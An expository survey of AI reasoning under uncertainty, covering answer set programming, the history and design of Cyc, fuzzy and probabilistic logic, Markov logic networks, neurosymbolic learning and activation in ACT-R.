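Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz supplied a firmer basis for many default rules in 1988, with a definition that later became the foundation of answer set programming. A program in this style consists of rules that may contain "not", where "not p" means that the program gives no way to derive p. The last part of the shooting story needs three rules and two facts:

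1. The gun is loaded after the wait if it was loaded before and its loading was not disturbed.
2. Fred's life is disturbed by the shot if the gun is loaded after the wait.
3. Fred is alive after the shot if he was alive before and his life was not disturbed.
4. The gun was loaded before the wait.
5. Fred was alive before the shot.

The test for whether a proposed set of conclusions is an answer set first deletes every rule containing "not p" where p is in the set, then removes the remaining "not" conditions. The proposed set is an answer set if it contains exactly the conclusions that follow from the resulting rules.

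In the expected course, the gun stays loaded and the shot disturbs Fred's life. The test deletes rule 3, because that rule requires that his life was not disturbed. It also removes the "not" condition from rule 1, which then gives a loaded gun, and rule 2 gives the disturbance of Fred's life. The derivation reproduces the proposed set exactly, so the test accepts it. In the unexpected course, the proposed set includes a disturbance of the gun's loading. No rule has that as its conclusion, so the derivation cannot reproduce the set and the test rejects it.

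Circumscription had allowed the unexpected course of events because a classical implication also works backwards, so if Fred survived, the gun must have been unloaded. Rules in answer set programming work only forwards, so an abnormality must be derived by a rule. The definition of an answer set determines which conclusions are correct before anyone writes a solver, and a builder can then prove whether a given solver finds them.

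Defaults can still conflict. The pair "p if not q" and "q if not p" has two answer sets, and "p if not p" by itself has none. Choosing between answer sets requires a further preference or more careful rules.

Cyc's builders made their main decisions before this work had matured. McDermott had promoted the wider effort to write common sense in logic, but he later drew mostly negative conclusions about it (McDermott, 1987).

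### Why Cyc dropped its certainty numbers

Before Cyc, Lenat built two programs that made discoveries by applying rules of thumb. Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* recounts that AM looked for interesting concepts in mathematics, and EURISKO also looked for new rules of thumb. EURISKO's fleet designs helped Lenat win a war-game tournament two years running, but both programs eventually stopped producing new ideas. Lenat concluded that a program needs a broad stock of common sense before it can keep learning.

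*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) describes the plan that followed, in which Lenat and Mary Shepherd would have people enter about a million everyday statements by hand. From the mid-1990s, the program would use these statements to learn more by reading. Typical statements were that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter while half a table is not a table. The project began at MCC, a research consortium of American technology companies, and became a separate company, Cycorp, in 1995.

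At first each assertion (Cyc's word for a statement in its knowledge base) had a numeric certainty factor. Lenat illustrated the difficulty of choosing these numbers with the claim that you can usually see another person's nose but not their heart. A builder might give it 0.99982, but people know only that the figure is high. Builders of expert systems had started adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule slightly override another.

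Any two numbers can be compared, which becomes a serious problem when many people write the rules. If one person gives a rule about noses 0.95 and a colleague gives a rule about mortgages 0.94, they have ranked the two rules without meaning to. A hundred thousand numbered rules contain about five billion such comparisons, and hardly anyone will have considered any particular one. In MYCIN, a single doctor could keep the meningitis rules on a consistent scale, but Lenat found the scheme unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

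Cyc's builders therefore kept numbers only where they had real statistics. They made most assertions true by default and added comparisons of the form "assertion A is less likely than assertion B" only where someone had a reason to. This required a language that could express statements about other statements, which Cyc's original language did badly. That language was frame-based, meaning it stored each concept as a list of named properties. The builders replaced it with one based on first-order logic but extended well beyond it.

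Defaults also greatly reduced the number of rules Cyc's builders had to write. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, ask how Cyc can tell that Bullwinkle the Moose is not Mickey Mouse. A separate rule for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would require tens of millions of rules. Cyc's builders instead linked Cyc to the biological classification of species and added a single rule that any two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other. Cyc applies this rule when it fails to find a subgroup link between two groups, so adding a link can remove a conclusion.

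### Arguments for and against

Almost every premise in Cyc is true only by default, so Cyc can often derive both a statement and its opposite. It then compares the arguments for each. Suppose that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but in this example most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. Cyc applies a rule that the more specific argument beats the more general one, and concludes that Fred speaks mainly Basque.

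*The Representation of Defaults in Cyc* (Guha, 1990) explains that Cyc stores such preferences in the knowledge base as explicit statements. Its builders chose this design because researchers kept changing their minds about how to choose between extensions or rank defaults. The underlying logical mechanism could then stay simple and, they hoped, fixed. The late-abnormality preference in the Yale story would be one such statement, and a user could inspect it or change it for one subject without altering the logic.

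This makes the preferences easier to examine but no better justified. Preferring the more specific argument is a policy about what to believe, and no fact about Spain makes it correct. The policy can also fail when the more specific argument comes from a less reliable source.

Dropping the numbers also left Cyc unable to measure how much doubt builds up along a chain of defaults. Lenat and Marcus work through a proof that a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. Its premises include that daughters are children, that people love their children, and that people smile when something makes them happy. They call the reasoning entirely sound, but several of these premises have exceptions, so it is a strong argument rather than a proof. They also say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all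 hundred would hold only 37% of the time. MYCIN's formula for chains would at least have lowered the score at each step.

### Microtheories

In Cyc's early years, all assertions went into one pool, and the builders had to remove as much context as they could from each one before adding it. This was difficult because much of what people say relies on unstated assumptions. For example, the statement that you can see other people's noses is true only if there is enough light and your eyesight is good.

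The builders then divided the pool into microtheories, contexts that each hold a set of assertions and the assumptions they share. A microtheory about total darkness can contain "you cannot see anything" without contradicting the assertion about noses. When Cyc imports an assertion from one microtheory into another, it adds any assumption that the two do not share as a condition. In the darkness microtheory, the assertion about noses becomes "if there is enough light, you can see people's noses", which is still true but has no use there.

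Contexts limit the damage from contradictions, which in classical logic allow a system to derive any statement. Cyc can name several Jedi in its Star Wars context and answer that there are none in its real-world context. When a new assertion appears to contradict an old one, a software tool alerts the person entering it, who can work out which context each belongs in. Contexts also make assertions shorter, since assertions in the 2023 context don't have to begin with "in the year 2023".

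Each microtheory is an object that other assertions can describe. One assertion might state that Canadian professional hockey is a special case of Canadian sport, so whatever holds in the general context also holds in the narrower one. Other assertions help determine which context a conclusion belongs to when its premises come from different contexts.

The method depends on people writing the assumptions down. Lenat and Marcus say that the vast majority of the details shared by a context's assertions will never be stated. Cyc cannot add an unstated assumption when it imports an assertion, so it may carry the assertion into a context where it is false. Builders also have to choose the right context for each new assertion. Lenat counted hundreds of long-lived contexts in 1995, and in 2023 he and Marcus reported about 10,000 named ones. Liu reports over 20,000 contexts in 2010, some of them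 50 levels deep in the hierarchy, and notes that even a trained person could need several minutes to choose one.

Copeland (1997), in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, reviewed Lenat and Guha's treatment of substance, causality, the frame problem, and reasoning from inconsistent beliefs, and found their solutions "disappointingly weak". Lenat wanted a set of microtheories, including several different models of time, that together covered the common cases. He had not looked for general solutions.

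### A thousand reasoners

The Cyc team separated the system's knowledge from its methods of reasoning. At what they called the epistemological level, every assertion appears in one expressive logical language. At the heuristic level, Cyc stores the same knowledge again in forms that speed up particular kinds of reasoning. People can therefore write an assertion without worrying about how a program will use it.

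Each special form has its own reasoner. To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links, from city to state to country and beyond, applying the same kind of rule used to infer that Ann is in the county. Cyc has a reasoner that works out all such chains in advance and looks up the answer in one step. Other reasoners solve sets of linear equations, apply the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 reasoners by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023.

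Cyc uses the most efficient reasoner that can make progress on a problem, then offers what remains of the problem to all its reasoners again. It repeats this until it has an answer or reaches a limit on time or other resources. It skips reasoners whose time estimates are too long and interrupts any that exceed their own estimates. If Cyc is still too slow for a new application, its builders show its steps to human experts and ask how the experts avoid so much work. The builders often turn the answer into another reasoner.

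The general theorem prover was meant to be Cyc's last resort. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat says that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The team found that this had been happening for decades, and they turned the prover off about ten years before the paper. The only effect Lenat reports is that Cyc sometimes runs a little faster.

Lenat had already written in 1995 that the project gave up completeness for expressiveness and efficiency. Part of that loss was unavoidable because Cyc's language eventually included higher-order logic, which can make general statements about properties and relations as well as about things. No mechanical proof system for higher-order logic can be both sound and complete under the standard interpretation. But Cyc's time limits and choice of reasoners sacrifice far more completeness than the mathematics requires.

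These shortcuts would only make a purely classical system miss some conclusions, but because Cyc uses defaults, they can also make it reach wrong ones. If Cyc finds that Fred is a Spaniard and runs out of time before finding where he lives, it will conclude that he speaks mainly Spanish at home. A longer search of the same knowledge base would give the opposite answer. The claim that Cyc's reasoning is sound also depends on all 1,100 reasoners being correct.

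*Regularity Document Generation and Cyc* (1995) describes an early attempt by outside users to generate argumentative texts from Cyc's knowledge base. It reports that Cyc was poorly suited to the deep logical reasoning the project needed because of shortcuts meant to speed it up by controlling the number of inferences. It also complains that Cyc's designers had moved away from explicit statements towards custom procedures, which obscured some of the knowledge.

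### Forty years of entering knowledge

By 1995, after about a hundred person-years of work, people had entered roughly a million assertions into Cyc by hand, using about 100,000 basic concepts. Liu puts the later total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat and Marcus give the same amount of labour and "tens of millions" of assertions.

Lenat expected knowledge entry to become much faster once the knowledge base was large enough to help with its own growth, which he compared to priming a pump. But the rate rose only from about 10,000 assertions per person-year for the first million to an average of about 15,000 for the full 30 million. Liu estimates that the cost per assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to $0.70 after 2015, but suggests that the later assertions may have been easier because many of them recorded business rules for particular customers.

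The project's forecasts were much more ambitious. Lenat and Guha's midterm report, *CYC* (1990), included an argument for how and why the work might end within five years. Liu collected other predictions from the project's publications and from interviews:

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| About 1990 | Cyc learns mainly by reading from about 1995 | People were still entering assertions by hand in 1995 |
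| 1995 | Cyc begins learning by reading and discovery within ten years | People still wrote and checked assertions by hand |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | About 30 million by 2022 |
| 2001 | Cyc has learned all that humanity knows by about 2011 | Not achieved |

In 2016 a company called Lucid began selling applications of Cyc. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat said that one reason was the "doneness" of Cyc, and that most of what remained to be added was specialist knowledge in fields such as finance and oncology. The original plan, though, was for the program to start learning for itself once its knowledge base was finished.

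Cyc did find practical uses. Lucid worked with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Lucid's system also flagged a possible case of insider dealing, partly because two people had once sat next to each other at work. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* also names the CIA and Goldman Sachs among the organisations that asked for Cyc's help.

### Was Cyc a failure?

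Liu concluded in 2025 that Cyc had failed and had never become the self-teaching general intelligence that Lenat promised. Liu added that its known commercial uses relied on standard methods that larger companies also sold, that it never performed on public benchmarks, and that Cycorp's secrecy left outsiders with no evidence of general intelligence.

Marcus, who worked with Lenat on the 2023 paper, was kinder. Writing just after Lenat's death that year, he called Cyc a pioneering experiment that "never fully gelled", and considered it neither a success nor a failure. He noted that the company was still in business after almost 40 years, and agreed that the biggest problem for academic researchers was that Cyc was proprietary. He also quoted Ken Forbus, an AI researcher whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades. Forbus regarded Cyc as the first demonstration that symbolic methods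 could capture significant parts of common sense, and as still the most expressive knowledge base of its kind. Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later joined Google, credits it with influential ideas about reasoning at scale and representing context.

These judgements mostly apply different standards to the same history. Cyc clearly failed to meet Lenat's own forecasts. Forbus praises what Cyc can represent, which outside researchers could examine in the parts that Cycorp released. But without public benchmark results, there is little evidence about how well the full system reasons with all that knowledge.

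Lenat asked in 1995 how far users would get with something simpler that lacked everyday common sense, and said that experience would settle the question. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of more than 50 researchers, holds that the question is still open. On many of the tasks Lenat had in mind for Cyc, at least, users got very far without it. The report acknowledges great progress in machine translation, speech understanding and spelling correction, for example, much of it due to neural networks and simpler databases of facts.

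The workshop's participants still wanted a large body of knowledge that people can inspect and verify, partly because neural networks provide no formal guarantees. They proposed an open resource that many groups could build together, with each piece of knowledge tied to its source and context. They named answer set programming as one suitable language. They also wanted support for different levels of certainty, which Cyc's builders had largely abandoned. They noted that much medical knowledge falls short of established fact, and that existing reasoning engines could not handle different levels of certainty in the way a doctor might choose.

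## Fuzzy truth and probabilities attached to logical sentences

MYCIN and early Cyc added certainty numbers to a logic with only two values, true and false. Other researchers changed the logic itself, so that a sentence could take any value from 0 to 1. This value is the degree to which a vague statement applies in fuzzy logic, and the chance that a definite statement is true in probabilistic logic.

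### Two meanings of 0.5

Suppose Ann is exactly 1.75 metres tall, which is neither clearly tall nor clearly short where she lives. Fuzzy logic might then give "Ann is tall" a truth value of 0.5. The probability that a coin hidden under a cup shows heads is also 0.5, but lifting the cup will reveal the answer. Measuring Ann again won't resolve whether she is tall, because her height was never in doubt. The forum discussion *Deleting paradoxes with fuzzy logic* gives the similar example of someone who says "my mother was half Irish" and does not expect to find out later that she was completely Irish.

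Degrees of truth and probabilities need different arithmetic. When a fair coin is tossed once, "heads", "tails" and "not tails" each have a probability of 0.5, but the probability of "heads and tails" is 0, while that of "heads and not tails" is 0.5. No formula can therefore calculate the probability of "A and B" from the probabilities of A and B alone, which only set limits on it. If A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4, "A and B" can have any probability from 0 to 0.4, and it has 0.24 if the two are independent. A program that applies the minimum rule to probabilities always gives the highest value in this range.

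Vagueness and uncertainty are not always clearly distinct. Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, suggested that the degree to which a 1.80-metre person is tall might be the probability that someone would call that person tall.

### Zadeh's rules

Lotfi Zadeh, who introduced fuzzy sets in 1965, gave three rules for combining degrees of truth:

- "A and B" gets the smaller of the two values.
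- "A or B" gets the larger.
- "Not A" gets 1 minus the value of A.

If "Ann is tall" has the value 0.5, then "Ann is not tall" also has 0.5, and so does "Ann is tall and not tall", which is false in classical logic. "Ann is tall or not tall", which is always true in classical logic, gets 0.5 as well.

*Fuzzy Logic*, by Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera, describes one way to interpret these values. Many voters accept or reject each statement, and its value is the share who accept it. Without further conditions, the shares are probabilities. They follow Zadeh's rules if each voter has a fixed level of scepticism and applies it consistently to compound statements. If Ann is a borderline case, "Ann is tall and not tall" can then get 0.5, because the less sceptical half of the voters accept both descriptions and the other half accept neither.

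Other rules for "and" have different drawbacks. One, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, adds the two values and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. It gives "tall and not tall" the value 0, as classical logic does. But it also gives "tall and tall" the value 0 when "tall" is half true, so repeating a half-true statement makes it completely false.

Logicians have developed several fuzzy logics with axioms and proofs. Cintula and colleagues report that many of them are sound and complete for their own truth values, even when they include the quantifiers "all" and "some". Łukasiewicz's first-order logic is an exception, because no computable set of axioms and ordinary rules yields all its valid formulas. A program can therefore use fuzzy values within a clean formalism, but the logic does not determine the starting values, such as 0.5 for a height of 1.75 metres.

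### Elkan's theorem

Elkan asked what happens if Zadeh's three rules are combined with a further requirement, that logically equivalent sentences must have equal values. In classical logic, these two sentences are both ways of writing "if A then B":

1. not (A and not B)
2. B or (not A and not B)

Suppose that A has the value 0.2 and B has 0.4. In sentence 1, "A and not B" gets the smaller of 0.2 and 0.6, which is 0.2, so the whole sentence gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In sentence 2, the part in brackets gets the smaller of 0.8 and 0.6, which is 0.6, and the whole sentence gets the larger of 0.4 and 0.6, also 0.6. These values differ, so the requirement does not allow A and B to have the values 0.2 and 0.4.

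Elkan repeated the argument with A and B swapped or negated, and proved that B's truth value must equal either A's or 1 minus A's. This applies to every pair of sentences, so the system can have at most two truth values.

Most of the fuzzy logic researchers who replied accepted the algebra but rejected the requirement. Zadeh said that the equivalence was a disguised form of the law of excluded middle ("B or not B" is always true), which fuzzy logic does not accept. Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets wrote that no author in the field had ever seriously proposed keeping all the classical equivalences. Zadeh's rules preserve only some of them, such as the De Morgan law that "not (A and B)" has the same value as "not A or not B".

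Elkan answered that dropping the law of excluded middle is not enough. Intuitionistic logic also rejects that law, but its equivalences still reduce Zadeh's system to two values. He also thought that someone building a system could easily use the disputed equivalence by accident while simplifying rules.

The fuzzy logicians' reply defends the formalism well, because a logic does not have to respect equivalences it never accepted. But Elkan's warning still matters to builders, because software that rewrites rules into classically equivalent forms may change their fuzzy values, so they cannot safely combine it with Zadeh's rules. Trillas and Alsina (2001) later showed, in *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered*, that uncountably many theories of fuzzy sets can keep the disputed equivalence if they give up De Morgan's laws.

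The same exchange shows how easily people confuse the two meanings of the numbers. Elkan imagined a melon with evidence of strength 0.5 that it is red inside and 0.8 that it is green outside. If a watermelon is defined as red inside and green outside, the minimum rule gives 0.5 for the melon being a watermelon. Elkan thought this too low, because the two findings reinforce each other. Dubois and colleagues objected that "red and green" cannot be more probable than "red". They are right if 0.5 is the final probability of red. But if 0.5 was estimated before considering the outside of the melon, the green skin should raise that estimate, and the minimum rule cannot make this adjustment.

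### Why fuzzy controllers worked

Fuzzy logic had most of its practical success in controllers, the programs that adjust a machine while it runs. Elkan's examples include a camcorder's image stabiliser and the automatic transmission of the 1994 Honda Accord.

A common type of fuzzy controller could run a heater with two rules. One sets the power to 2,000 watts if the room is cold, and the other sets it to 500 watts if the room is warm. If the current temperature counts as cold to degree 0.3 and warm to degree 0.7, the controller sets the power to the weighted average, 0.3 × 2,000 + 0.7 × 500 = 950 watts. As the room warms up, the power falls smoothly instead of switching between two settings.

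Elkan argued that fuzzy controllers succeed for reasons that have little to do with fuzzy logic. They usually have fewer than 100 rules, often fewer than 20, and no rule uses another rule's conclusion. Engineers or learning algorithms then adjust the numbers until the machine runs well. Hamid Berenji of NASA Ames replied that fuzzy sets are the reason so few rules are needed, because each rule covers a wide range of conditions and the controller interpolates between them. His point is fair, but it does not support using Zadeh's rules in long chains of reasoning.

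Elkan also searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers and found no deployed expert system that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. Critics offered several counterexamples, including CADIAG-2, a medical diagnosis program. Elkan checked most of them and found that the papers described clinical trials, prototypes or programming tools. In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk considers the distinction between controllers and expert systems unfounded, but agrees that fuzzy logicians still have to explain why their logic is the right one for vagueness and uncertainty.

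### Nilsson's probabilistic logic

*Probabilistic Logic* (Nilsson, 1986) defines the probability of a logical sentence as the total probability of the possible worlds in which it is true. Each possible world is a consistent way of making the sentences true or false, and the probabilities of all the worlds add up to 1. If every probability is 0 or 1, the result is ordinary logic.

For example, let A be "the road is icy", with a probability of 0.7, and let "A implies B" have a probability of 0.8, where B is "the bus is late". There are four possible worlds:

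| World | "A implies B" | Probability |
|---|---|---:|
| Icy, late | True | 0.5 |
| Icy, on time | False | 0.2 |
| Not icy, late | True | 0 to 0.3 |
| Not icy, on time | True | The rest of the 0.3 |

"A implies B" is false only if the road is icy and the bus is on time, so that world must have a probability of 0.2. The two icy worlds add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.5 for an icy road and a late bus. The other two worlds share the remaining 0.3, but nothing in the premises determines how. The probability that the bus is late is therefore somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8. In general,

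P(A) + P(A implies B) − 1 ≤ P(B) ≤ P(A implies B).

The probability of "A implies B" differs from the conditional probability of B given A. People who say that the bus is late on 80% of icy days usually mean the conditional probability. If A has probability 0.7, and A and B are both true with probability 0.5, then "A implies B" has probability 0.8, but the conditional probability is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71.

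Some combinations of probabilities are impossible. If the probability of ice were only 0.1, the world with an icy road and a punctual bus could not have a probability of 0.2. Nilsson suggested moving inconsistent probabilities to a nearby consistent set, perhaps changing the user's figures more than the expert's. This adjustment would be a fudge factor, because the logic does not determine which consistent set to choose.

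The range also widens along a chain of rules. If a second rule leads from B to C, also with probability 0.8, C can have any probability from 0.3 to 0.8. After four such rules, the lower limit reaches 0. The 37% estimate for Cyc's hundred-step arguments assumed that the steps were independent. Without that assumption, the lower limit is 0.

Nilsson's logic is still monotonic. A new premise can only rule out some of the consistent sets of probabilities, so it may narrow the range for B's probability but can never move that probability outside the range.

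### Getting a single number

A range may not be enough to act on. A passenger who will leave home early whenever the chance of a late bus is above 0.6 cannot decide from a range of 0.5 to 0.8. An engineer has to add an assumption to get a single number.

The engineer could assume that A and B are independent, which makes the probability of B 1 − 0.2/0.7, or about 0.71. But then ice has no bearing on whether the bus is late, and someone who writes a rule from ice to lateness probably means that it does. The engineer cannot instead assume that the two premises, "A" and "A implies B", are independent, because the probability that both are true would then be 0.56, and the given numbers already fix it at 0.5.

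A more common assumption is maximum entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ p log p, which is largest when the probabilities are as even as the premises allow. In the bus example, maximizing entropy divides the remaining 0.3 equally between the two worlds without ice, so the probability of a late bus is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. Nilsson derived the general formula behind this result and found that a geometric approximation gave the same answer.

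But the answer can depend on how the builder describes the world. Suppose the program distinguishes between slightly late and very late buses. There are now three possibilities without ice, and maximum entropy gives each a probability of 0.1. The probability that the bus is late rises to 0.7, although nobody has learned anything new about ice or buses.

Zadeh thought that assumptions like independence and maximum entropy tended to be ad hoc and hard to justify. Other researchers have tried to put them on a firmer basis. *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* (Grove, Halpern and Koller, 1994) treats all possible worlds with a given number of individuals as equally likely. A statement's probability is then the share of the worlds fitting the knowledge base in which it is true. The method is systematic, but treating the worlds as equally likely is still an assumption. Nilsson's definition of probability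 does not require that assumption, so it counts as a fudge factor when a builder adds it to Nilsson's logic.

### The cost of exact answers

Exact probabilities also take a lot of computation. Twelve sentences can have 4,096 combinations of truth values, and each additional sentence can double the number. Nilsson considered his exact methods impractical beyond about a dozen sentences in the worst case, and proposed an approximation that uses only the worlds closest to the given probabilities.

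Better programming cannot remove this problem in general. If every atomic statement is an independent fair coin toss, the probability of a formula is the number of combinations of truth values that make it true, divided by the total number of combinations. A program that calculates exact probabilities for any formula can therefore count the combinations that make it true. This counting problem is #P-complete. It is at least as hard as finding out whether any combination makes the formula true, and nobody has found a method that is fast in every case.

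Many probabilistic systems reduce their calculations to weighted model counting. A solver multiplies the weights of the atomic facts in each world that satisfies a formula, then adds up the products. Belle notes that belief networks, Markov logic networks and the probabilistic programming language ProbLog can all use this method. Improving one solver can therefore help several kinds of system, though the worst cases remain hard.

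### Markov logic networks

Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov Logic Networks*, proposed attaching weights to the formulas of first-order logic instead of probabilities. A world that violates a formula becomes less probable but not impossible, and a larger weight makes the violation more costly. For a finite set of objects, the probability of a world x is

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(x)).

Here wᵢ is the weight of formula i, and nᵢ(x) is the number of instances of the formula that are true in world x. A general rule about people, for example, has one instance for each person. Z is the sum of the exponential terms for all worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

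The bus example needs two formulas. The first, "the road is icy", has a weight of 1.204, which multiplies a world's score by about 3.33 if the formula is true. The second, "if the road is icy, the bus is late", has a weight of 0.916, which multiplies the score by 2.5 if the formula is true.

| World | Score | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Icy, late | 3.33 × 2.5 = 8.33 | 0.50 |
| Icy, on time | 3.33 | 0.20 |
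| Not icy, late | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| Not icy, on time | 2.5 | 0.15 |

When the probability of ice is 0.7 and the probability of the implication "if there is ice, the bus is late" is 0.8, the maximum-entropy probability of a late bus is exactly 0.65. Richardson and Domingos explain that the weights in Markov logic are the ones maximum entropy would give if the formulas had to hold with specified probabilities. Markov logic therefore builds in the maximum-entropy assumption that an engineer would have to add to Nilsson's logic.

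Once the objects, formulas and weights are fixed, every question has one correct answer, even if no computer can find it quickly. Richardson and Domingos proved that if the formulas are consistent and all their weights are equal and grow without limit, the network gives the same conclusions as classical logic over the same finite set of objects. Contradictions do much less damage than in classical logic. If two people enter opposite statements with equal weights, the statements cancel out, and a program can still answer questions about other subjects.

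A Markov logic network cannot represent ignorance as a range of probabilities. McCarthy had objected to formalisms that require numerical probabilities because people do not ordinarily have the information to supply them. Belle makes the related point that Markov logic networks and ProbLog each define a single distribution, so it is difficult to specify only that a statement has a probability of at most 0.6.

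### What the weights mean

A formula's weight does not by itself determine the formula's probability. One of Richardson and Domingos's example formulas, that people without friends smoke, has a weight of 2.3. Each friendless person who does not smoke therefore makes a world about ten times less probable, other things being equal. But formulas usually share atoms, so changing whether one formula is true often changes whether others are true.

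The effect of a weight also depends on the number of objects. Suppose the only formula is "if machine x is faulty, the alarm sounds", with a weight of 1, and no other information is available. With one machine, the probability that the alarm sounds is 0.59. With ten machines it is 0.98, because a silent alarm violates the rule once for every faulty machine. A weight that works well in a small factory may give absurd results in a large one. *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* (2025) studies this kind of dependence.

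Richardson and Domingos therefore recommend learning the weights from data, or from estimates of how often each formula holds. The ideal procedure adjusts the weights until the network predicts as many true instances of each formula as the data contain. Weights learned this way are not fudge factors, because the data and the definition determine them.

Both parts of the comparison can be too slow to compute exactly. Richardson and Domingos tested their method on a university computer science department with 2,707 named people, courses, publications and other items. Four volunteers supplied a knowledge base of 96 formulas, which contradicted one another. The program had to predict who advised whom. Only 3,380 of the more than 4.1 million possible atomic facts were true.

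The program answered questions using Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks a new value for one fact at a time, given the facts connected to it, and counts how often each fact is true. During learning, the sampling did not converge in a reasonable time, and the unconverged samples gave poor weights. Richardson and Domingos instead chose weights that maximised the pseudo-likelihood, which measures how well the network predicts each fact from its neighbours' true values, and penalised large weights to prevent overfitting. They report that the resulting networks had advantages over purely logical and purely probabilistic methods.

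The weighted formulas do not determine the number of samples or the size of the penalty. Researchers must choose both, so the computation again relies on fudge factors. Unlike MYCIN's combining formulas, the definition specifies the correct answer for a given set of weights, so researchers can measure an approximation's error on problems small enough to solve exactly.

### Combining logic with neural networks

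Much of the recent work connects logical rules to neural networks. In the benchmark MNISTAdd, for example, a network is given images of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. If two digits add up to 3, the rules of arithmetic leave four possibilities: 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0. The program has to use these possibilities to train the network to recognise each digit.

Fuzzy and probabilistic logic can both be combined with neural networks, because a network's outputs can serve as degrees of truth or as probabilities. DeepProbLog, for instance, combines neural networks with ProbLog and sends errors back through the logical calculation to adjust the network. Belle reports that training with logical constraints takes fewer examples than learning the constraints from data, and that some designs ensure that every output satisfies them.

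*EM-NeSy* (2026) presents a method that alternates between using the rules to estimate the hidden symbols, such as the digits behind a sum, and training the network to match those estimates. This avoids sending errors back through the logic. With exact inference, the method was as accurate as the standard approach but trained faster and used less memory. It could also run on all the tested problems where exact inference took too long.

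Those larger problems still depended on approximation. Keeping only the most likely set of digits often gave poor results on MNISTAdd. A more general sampling method matched or beat the best previous results on all the smaller problems and in some runs on the larger ones. Training still worked with moderate errors in the estimates, but as the errors grew, the results varied more and training could fail.

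Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation that the logic itself requires. *DeepProofLog* (2025) is about making proofs more efficient in logic programs that contain neural networks. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) describes converting a formal account of a subject's concepts into a probabilistic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications. A program can reuse a suitable circuit for many questions, and each answer takes time proportional to the circuit's size. For some sets of rules, though, the circuit can be exponentially large.

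## Activation and attention: choosing what to reason about

A truth value, such as a certainty factor, fuzzy degree or probability, indicates how far a program should rely on a statement, but not which statement to work on next. A knowledge base of a million statements contains about 500 billion pairs, and the rules of a logic let a program try them in any order. Inference control is the part of a reasoner that chooses the next step and decides when to stop.

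Theorem provers use general strategies to choose what to reason about, such as working from the latest result, and Cyc's builders relied on time limits. Other researchers gave every item in memory a number, separate from its truth value, so that the program would tend to use items with high numbers first. Psychologists call this number activation.

### Activation in ACT-R

ACT-R is a symbolic model of human thought that John Anderson and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) describes it as arguably the most successful cognitive architecture, or general design for a mind. ACT-R stores facts as small symbolic structures called chunks, such as "3 + 4 = 7", and skills as if-then rules. When a rule needs a fact, ACT-R tries to retrieve the chunk from memory, and the chunk's activation determines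 whether the retrieval succeeds and how long it takes.

Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, give the formula for base-level activation, the part that depends on past use:

B = ln(Σ tⱼ^(−d))

Here tⱼ is the time since the chunk's jth use, and d is the decay rate, normally 0.5. Each use therefore contributes 1 divided by the square root of its age. If the program used a chunk 1, 4 and 9 seconds ago, the contributions are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. They add up to 1.83, and the activation is the logarithm of that sum, 0.61. After ten more seconds without another use, the activation falls to −0.23.

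A chunk's activation also depends on the current goal. Each element of the goal spreads activation to the chunks connected with it, so the goal of adding 8 and 4 makes "8 + 4 = 12" easier to retrieve. The strength of each connection is S − ln(fan), where S is a constant, often about 2, and the fan is the number of facts connected with the element. An element connected with many facts therefore adds less activation to each. ACT-R divides a fixed total weight among the elements, multiplies each connection's strength by its element's weight, and adds the results to the chunk's base-level activation.

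ACT-R then adds random noise and retrieves a chunk only if the result is above a threshold τ. For a chunk with activation A, the probability of retrieval is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s)),

where s sets the amount of noise and is typically about 0.4. With a threshold of 0 and no help from the context, the chunk in the example has an 82% chance of retrieval at first and a 36% chance ten seconds later. The fact itself is as true as before. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, notes that ACT-R has no explicit mechanism for forgetting facts, but a chunk with low enough activation will never be retrieved.

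ACT-R also has to choose between rules. In the 2004 version, a rule's utility is PG − C, where P is the estimated probability that using the rule will achieve the goal, G is the value of the goal and C is the expected cost, usually in time. If a goal is worth 20 seconds of effort, a rule that succeeds 90% of the time and takes 5 seconds has a utility of 13. A rule that takes 1 second but succeeds only 60% of the time has a utility of 11. ACT-R adds noise here too, so it sometimes picks the second rule.

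### Which numbers come from human data

ACT-R's modellers fit some of these numbers to people's behaviour in experiments. In a 1985 experiment, Peter Pirolli and Anderson had people practise for ten days at recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". Each person and each place appeared in either one or three sentences. In the model, a sentence whose person and place each appear in three sentences has an activation 0.73 lower than one whose person and place each appear in only one. Retrieval time is F·e^(−A), so the memory search should take about twice as long.

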